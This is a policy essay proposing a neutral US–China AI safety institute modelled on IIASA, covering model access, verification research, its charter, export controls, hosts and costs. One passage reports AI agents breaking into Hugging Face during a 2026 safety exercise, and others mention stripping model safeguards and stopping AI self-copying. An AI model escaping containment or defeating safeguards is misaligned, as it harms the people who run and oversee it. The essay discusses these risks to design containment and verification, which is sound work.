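An AI safety institute would often need models that private companies could refuse to share, whereas in 1972 nobody owned the subjects that IIASA studied.

Companies have good reasons to refuse access to their models. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, note that people with access to a model might copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn enough about how the company built it to build their own. Their suggested remedies include dividing up information so that no researcher sees everything, limiting how people can use the model, reviewing the work internally and restricting who can join. That last measure would make sense for a project led by the American and British governments, which is how Ho and colleagues expect such a project to start, but a neutral institute could not use it to keep out a country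 it was meant to include.

Ho and colleagues suggest letting safety researchers hold a second post at the institute, so that it doesn't draw them away from the companies. At an institute shared by rival countries, an employee who knew an American company's secrets would be working alongside Chinese colleagues, and the company would have to trust the employee to keep quiet. Most of IIASA's staff had no such secrets.

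Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would avoid much of this. Researchers can run them on their own computers, examine their internals, retrain them and try to make their safety measures fail, without asking the developer or telling it what they find. American and Chinese researchers already use open-weight models from each other's countries. Among the NeurIPS papers in WIRED's analysis, 106 with Chinese authors used Llama, from the American company Meta, and 63 with American authors used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

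The best open-weight models generally trail the best private ones. This gap matters little for verification research, which needs a realistic workload more than a capable model. It probably matters somewhat for interpretability, depending on how well findings carry over to the private models. It matters most for judging whether a particular new model is safe to release, since tests on an older open model cannot establish that. An institute that relied on open models could therefore develop methods but could not inspect new private models.

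The supply of open models is also uncertain. A company can stop publishing its weights, and a government worried about terrorists might forbid their publication. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the risk of large-scale harm, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. If governments came to agree with them, a neutral institute would still have the models it had already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated.

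An institute that uses open models would still need security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a safety exercise, so a laboratory that tests agents has to contain them as well as keep intruders out. An incident at a shared institute could be worse politically, because each government might suspect the other's staff of causing it. The institute would need to keep its test computers off the internet, store records where the agents could not alter them and let staff from either side stop an experiment.

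### Would secrecy leave anything worth doing?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the institute would hardly matter. The most important safety work may concern the newest models, which companies will not share. As AI becomes more important to armies, governments will probably tighten security further. Barnett and Scher describe a possible future, which they consider dangerous, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide. Such a project would probably not admit Chinese researchers. The institute would then have only older models and published methods, which universities can already study.

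This argument seems strong against an institute for AI safety in general. If researchers in Pittsburgh and Beijing can both download a model and publish what they find, an institute in Geneva may help them become friends and work faster, but at great expense. When IIASA opened, scientists from the two blocs had few other places to work together. American and Chinese AI researchers still write papers together every year.

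The argument is weaker against an institute that concentrates on verification. Its main purpose would be to produce methods that both governments trusted, and a better method from a secret American laboratory would not do that. Baker and colleagues argue that countries may be unwilling to limit their own AI development unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. Even Barnett and Scher, who are much more pessimistic than most, want governments to build the means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it if they decide to. Their proposal would need verification, whatever they thought of the institute's other research.

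Sharing can also make sense between rivals when the technology is simple enough. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Americans could explain early versions without revealing secrets about the weapons, and they were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a reliable way to stop an AI system copying itself might be similar. But the Americans did not need an institute to hand over a design, so the example supports sharing safety methods more than creating a joint laboratory.

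Developing verification together might take years, and a crisis might not leave governments that long if they started only once they had decided to negotiate. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects and attempts to defeat the methods to begin early, so that governments have tested tools when they need them. The two governments may never want an agreement, in which case the tools would go unused. That would waste money, but much less than negotiating an agreement that neither side could check.

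## Who could host, fund and govern a neutral AI safety institute?

An institute that worked mainly on verification and shared testing standards would still need members, money and a building. IIASA's charter is the obvious model, and most of its clauses would work for AI with some changes. The main obstacles are chips and private companies, which IIASA's founders barely had to think about.

### IIASA's charter, rewritten for AI

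Some of the arrangements of 1972 were in the charter, and others were understandings between the negotiators.

| Clause | IIASA in 1972 | An AI safety institute | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | one scientific organisation per country | the same, with a reserve organisation ready to take over each seat | yes |
| Director and chair | American director, Soviet chair | an American and a Chinese, who swap posts at each change of director | with changes |
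| Dues | large equal shares for the superpowers, small equal shares for the rest | a cap on any one member's share | with changes |
| Veto | each bloc had enough votes to block a decision | the American and Chinese members must both agree on a few listed questions | with changes |
| Hiring | the director chose, partly from members' lists | the same, with one set of conflict-of-interest rules for everybody | with changes |
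| Publication | no secret research, and a disclaimer on each paper | the same, with a short delay for dangerous findings | with changes |
| Topics | peaceful subjects | a precise list, starting with verification and testing standards | with changes |
| Companies' unreleased models | no equivalent | access for testing | blocked |
| Exemption from export controls | the Soviets hinted at one and then dropped it | a standing licence for advanced chips | blocked for now |

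The membership clause might help with Taiwan as it once helped with East Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China does not recognise it as a country. If the members are scientific organisations, a Taiwanese academy could join under a name that doesn't imply statehood, much as Taiwan's athletes compete in the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei". China might still refuse to accept this. The institute could probably manage without a Taiwanese member, whereas the Soviets would hardly have accepted IIASA without the East Germans.

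A neutral AI institute would need more careful expulsion rules than IIASA adopted in 1972. According to IIASA's *Governance*, the Council votes on whether to admit a country and whether to end its membership. If an AI institute let a simple majority expel a member, a Western majority could remove the Chinese member over an unrelated dispute.

China would be less willing than the Soviet Union was to leave the director's post to North Americans for 25 years. McDonald notes that the United States led the world in systems analysis, and that important people in both countries thought the Soviets could learn from it. Chinese researchers are much closer to the Americans' equals in AI. Swapping the posts every three or six years would reduce continuity somewhat, but it seems easier to defend in Beijing. The director should have a deputy from the other country, as Howard Raiffa did, with the power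 to stop an experiment but not to countersign cheques.

IIASA's veto relied on two blocs of similar size, and China has no such bloc. Suppose an AI institute has twelve founders: the United States and six allies, China and two friendly countries, and two countries close to neither. Under IIASA's three-quarters rule, nine votes pass a measure, so the seven Western members and the two unaligned ones could overrule China on anything. Raising the requirement to ten votes would let China's group of three block a measure, but only if both friends voted with it. It would be simpler for the charter to require both the United States and China to agree on admissions, expulsions, the budget and the list of research topics. Other members may resent this, but the rule would be clear to them.

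The veto should not cover hiring or publication. IIASA's director has chosen the staff since 1972, and about two-thirds of them still come from member countries, roughly the share the charter originally set for research scholars. Pay is the harder problem. IIASA (2026) reports more than 3,000 applications for 30 vacancies in 2025, but an AI engineer could earn several times an IIASA salary at a company. If AI companies topped up the salaries, as the National Academy of Sciences did for some Americans at IIASA, the staff would get part of their income from the firms whose products they tested.

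IIASA could publish everything because none of its findings were dangerous to publish. A researcher who discovers how to strip the safeguards from a widely used AI model should tell its developer before publishing the method. Software security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI institute could do the same, as long as it told its American and Chinese members at the same time and nobody could extend the deadline. Otherwise the delay would become the censorship that IIASA's Eastern members and Japan once asked for.

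A vague clause on research topics would also be riskier for an AI safety institute than it was for IIASA. "AI safety" could cover both a method for checking a data centre's records and a study of how to attack a data centre, so the charter should list the permitted topics and let the members revise the list every few years.

### Where the companies fit

IIASA had no company members. An AI institute would have to decide what role to give companies, since a few firms own the models it would most like to examine.

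The argument for giving AI companies votes is that they could then hardly refuse to cooperate. But a company would be voting on tests of its own product or a competitor's, and American firms would outnumber Chinese ones or the reverse. The companies' record on safety planning also weakens the case. Wallsten cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which none of seven leading companies scored above C+ overall or above D for planning against existential dangers. A campaigning group's grades are not neutral evidence, but an already suspicious government would probably notice them.

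An early plan for IIASA included a conference that would advise the Council without running the institute. An AI institute could revive that body as a better place for companies, with equal numbers from each country. Developers, chip makers and cloud providers could comment on research plans and warn that a proposed test was impractical, but they would have no vote.

Access to models should rest on contracts, because companies can change their voluntary policies. In February 2026, as Wallsten recounts, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, and cited competitive pressure. A contract could specify which model version the institute received, how long it had access, and who would see the results. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not prevent publication. Few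 companies would sign this for an unreleased model at an institute with staff from a rival country, which is why that clause is blocked. They might sign if both governments made outside testing a condition of release and accepted the institute's results.

Company money is easier to arrange. Under the industrial programme that IIASA started in 1979, American corporations gave money to the National Academy of Sciences, which awarded it to IIASA projects. An AI institute could use academies in the same way and publish each donor's name and amount so that outsiders could check its funding.

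There is at least one recent sign that a leading AI company will work with a neutral institute. In 2025 Google DeepMind and IIASA, which has Chinese, Russian and Iranian members, combined AI with observations from volunteers to build a global dataset of forests. However, mapping forests is very different from studying the inside of a frontier model.

### What the law allowed in late 2026

American export controls are the most serious legal obstacle. On 19 November 2026 a new rule extended them to cover remote access to advanced chips as well as shipments. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, said that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also represents Washington in the AI dialogue with Beijing, so the officials who could arrange an exemption for a joint institute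 are close to those who tightened the controls.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation by TechCrunch, puts that amount at roughly the full capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Splitting the work between connected data centres does not get around the limit.

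A neutral institute would not be a Chinese company, so Chinese researchers on its staff would probably not count towards the limit. But the rule's exact scope is unclear. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. If the institute retrained a Chinese company's model to see whether its safeguards survived, then sent the new version back, a cautious supplier might refuse to serve the institute.

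The institute's governance could also cause trouble. Suppliers have to ask a data centre whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A cautious lawyer might see a Chinese chair's veto over the budget as indirect control. Leaving all decisions about the computers to the director, free of the chair's veto, would partly solve this, but less so in years when the director was Chinese. The US government might then insist on an American or third-country head of computing.

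A small institute could avoid most of this by using fewer than 750 such chips, which would keep it under the limit even if officials counted every one as serving Chinese companies. It would also have to make sure that no Chinese company bought the chips or used most of their capacity, since the bureau holds that older controls already cover those cases.

The rule could still change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments. The rule already exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or content to customers, and supporters of an institute could cite that precedent to ask for a narrow exception for published safety research. Without one, the institute would depend on licences that officials consider case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes.

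The same rule removed one barrier to sharing the weights of advanced AI models, an export classification from an earlier regulation that the government never enforced. Companies' own reluctance is now probably a bigger obstacle than that classification ever was.

Under American law, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can also count as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in California. The restriction does not apply to published information, or generally to basic research that scientists intend to publish. A rule against secret work like IIASA's would therefore also keep most of the institute's discussions outside the controls. The controls might still restrict verification research, because people who design devices to monitor chips may need unpublished details of how the chips work.

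A 2022 American law bars people in certain foreign talent programmes, including some run by China, from working on federally funded research. An American academic whose salary from the institute was partly funded by a Chinese government body would want written assurance that the institute was not such a programme. Visas can also be an obstacle. In 2020 a proclamation restricted American visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers whom Washington linked to China's military. Visa rules matter less if the institute is in a third country, because American and Chinese researchers can meet there without entering each other's countries.

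China's own controls might require a company to get permission before handing over test data or training methods. Its 2021 Data Security Law regulates the export of data that the state considers important, and since 2020 its list of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as those for personalised recommendations. A 2012 law also lets officials stop a citizen from leaving if they think the trip may endanger national security. Officials may not need that law to discourage researchers from taking part. After the NeurIPS quarrel in 2026, a scientific association made submitting a conference paper less attractive just by changing how it counted such papers.

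A researcher from Beijing might need approval to leave China, and one from Pittsburgh might need legal advice before speaking. China and the United States could remove much of the uncertainty by issuing a general permission for named staff and listed topics before the institute opened. If they were unwilling to do even that, it would be an early sign that the project would fail.

### Five possible hosts

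**Switzerland** belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, and Geneva hosted the first American–Chinese government talks on AI in 2024. Its universities are strong in computer science, which Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger cited in Diplomatic Courier as part of their case for Switzerland. Swiss law lets the government grant legal immunities to some international bodies that no treaty created, so the institute could stay nongovernmental. The new chip rule did not add Switzerland to the destinations that need a licence, and the country issues its own visas within the common European system. But its neutrality has limits. It adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Beijing would want to know whether it would do the same to China. Employing people there is also expensive.

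**Austria** already hosts a neutral East–West institute, IIASA. Americans, Chinese and Russians are all among its largest national groups, and its fellowship scheme has places each year for up to three Iranians and two Israelis, so visas are evidently manageable. The new chip rule did not add Austria to its list. Austria's legal privileges for IIASA began with taxes and customs, and IIASA's *Gender Equality Report 2025* (2026) states that the institute operates under Austrian labour law, so an AI institute might need stronger protection against courts or police seizing its records. Austria is militarily neutral but applies EU sanctions, and its AI research base is smaller than Switzerland's. Putting the new institute inside IIASA would save years of negotiation, since the United States and China are already members. But Russia and Iran are also members, so American suppliers would have to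 consider them as well as China.

**Singapore** gets on well with the American and Chinese governments and brought researchers from both countries together to write its 2025 consensus on AI safety research. It has a serious research base and its own testing software, and it can grant immunities and work passes quickly. It also imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, which few of its neighbours did. The difficulty is getting chips, because the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, except for recipients headquartered in the United States, who must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress is unlikely to ease its scrutiny soon. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were seeking records on whether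 American officials had mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore. Singapore would therefore be a better home for meetings than for a large computing cluster.

**The United Arab Emirates** is the most plausible Gulf host. It has money, close ties to Washington, good relations with Beijing and a university in Abu Dhabi devoted to AI. It has not joined Western sanctions on Russia, and it has experience hosting international bodies such as the renewable energy agency IRENA. Researchers from both sides could probably get visas easily. The chip rule requires a licence unless the deal involves only entities that Washington has approved in advance, so the institute would probably have to rent chips from one of them. The Emirates also sponsor their own AI models, which gives the government a stake in the institute's results, and researchers would have less protection if they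 published something it disliked.

**Shanghai** has more AI researchers than any of these, a supply of good open-weight models and a new intergovernmental organisation for AI. But the Chinese government would be a party to every dispute the institute was supposed to stay out of. It would issue the visas, grant the immunities and decide which data could leave. American chips would need a licence, and American researchers would work under Chinese security law. San Francisco would fail for the same reasons, with the US government in the Chinese government's place.

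For a small institute, the choice is between Switzerland and Austria, and it is fairly close. Austria would probably be quicker and cheaper, while recruiting AI researchers would be easier in Switzerland. IIASA's American negotiators preferred London or Paris to Vienna for a similar reason, but IIASA still attracted well-known Western scientists.

### What it would cost

In 2025 IIASA spent €33.6 million and employed the equivalent of 362 full-time staff, or about €93,000 per person, including buildings, travel and administration. AI researchers would cost more, so the estimates below range from IIASA's figure to twice that.

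For computing, the estimates assume that renting one H100-class chip costs $2 to $3 an hour and that the institute keeps its chips running all year. The price could easily be wrong by half. The estimates also treat a dollar and a euro as equal, since the other uncertainties are much larger.

| | Small institute | Institute able to test frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 80 | 300 |
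| Staff and running costs a year | €7–15 million | €28–56 million |
| Chips | 250 | 5,000 |
| Computing a year | €4–7 million | €88–131 million |
| Total a year | about €12–21 million | about €115–187 million |

The small institute could work on verification, testing standards and modest open-weight models for a third to two-thirds of IIASA's budget. The large one could run the biggest open models, retrain them and test agents over long tasks. It would cost three and a half to nearly six times IIASA's budget, and most of the difference would go to computing.

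Wallsten's proposed institute, which would do no work on models, would cost about $860,000 a year for each of its fourteen resident scholars, though that presumably also covers support staff and visitors. On his figures, even the small institute's staff budget looks tight. The €35 billion proposed for a European "CERN for AI" would fund the large institute for roughly 190 to 300 years.

If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its server and cooling, the large institute's 5,000 chips would use nearly 44,000 megawatt-hours a year. IIASA bought 513 megawatt-hours from outside suppliers in 2025. The large institute would not fit in a palace like IIASA's and would almost certainly rent space in a commercial data centre, whose owners would have to satisfy the American rule. It would also be far above the 750-chip limit if Washington decided that the work was for Chinese companies. The cheaper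 institute would therefore have fewer legal problems.

### Who would pay, and what if one power left?

IIASA now gets about 27 per cent of its income from members and 71 per cent from contracts and grants. Its listed funders include both a research office of the US Navy and Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, so one institute can take American and Chinese money when the subject is uncontroversial. But an AI safety institute that depended on contracts would test whatever its clients wanted tested, so it should probably rely more on dues and gifts than IIASA does.

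If the small institute cost €20 million a year, the United States and China could each pay 15 per cent, the other members 40 per cent between them, and an endowment from foundations and companies the remaining 30 per cent. The host would provide the building, as Austria did. To produce €6 million a year at the usual 4 or 5 per cent, the endowment would have to be €120 million to €150 million, which a few rich donors could provide. Covering the same share of a €150 million annual budget would take an endowment of about €1 billion.

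Under this formula, if the United States left, the institute would lose €3 million. If half of the other members' money went as well, it would lose €7 million, or 35 per cent of its budget. Under IIASA's original formula, in which each superpower paid a third, the same departures would cost €10 million, half the budget. A cap on dues helps, but it does little to protect the institute if other members follow the United States out, as the Royal Society did in 1982.

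The charter could require a year's notice before a member withdraws, let the reserve organisation take over the seat, and allow researchers to finish their contracts. The American member should be a private academy, as it was in 1982, rather than a federal agency.

Money was most of what Washington could withhold in 1982, but today it could also restrict the institute's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if their use changes. The American government could hurt the institute by disputing how it used its chips or by refusing licences for replacements. China could call its researchers home or stop new ones from leaving. Owning some of the chips outright and holding spare parts would let the institute keep working for a while, perhaps a year or two.

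The work might not survive a withdrawal either. IIASA could keep modelling acid rain without the White House because European governments still wanted the results. But a verification institute has to produce tools that both Washington and Beijing trust, and if one of them left, it would have good reason to suspect any devices the other's scientists went on to build. The institute should therefore publish its designs, test results and failed attempts as it goes, so that a government that leaves can still examine the earlier work and perhaps use it if it returns.
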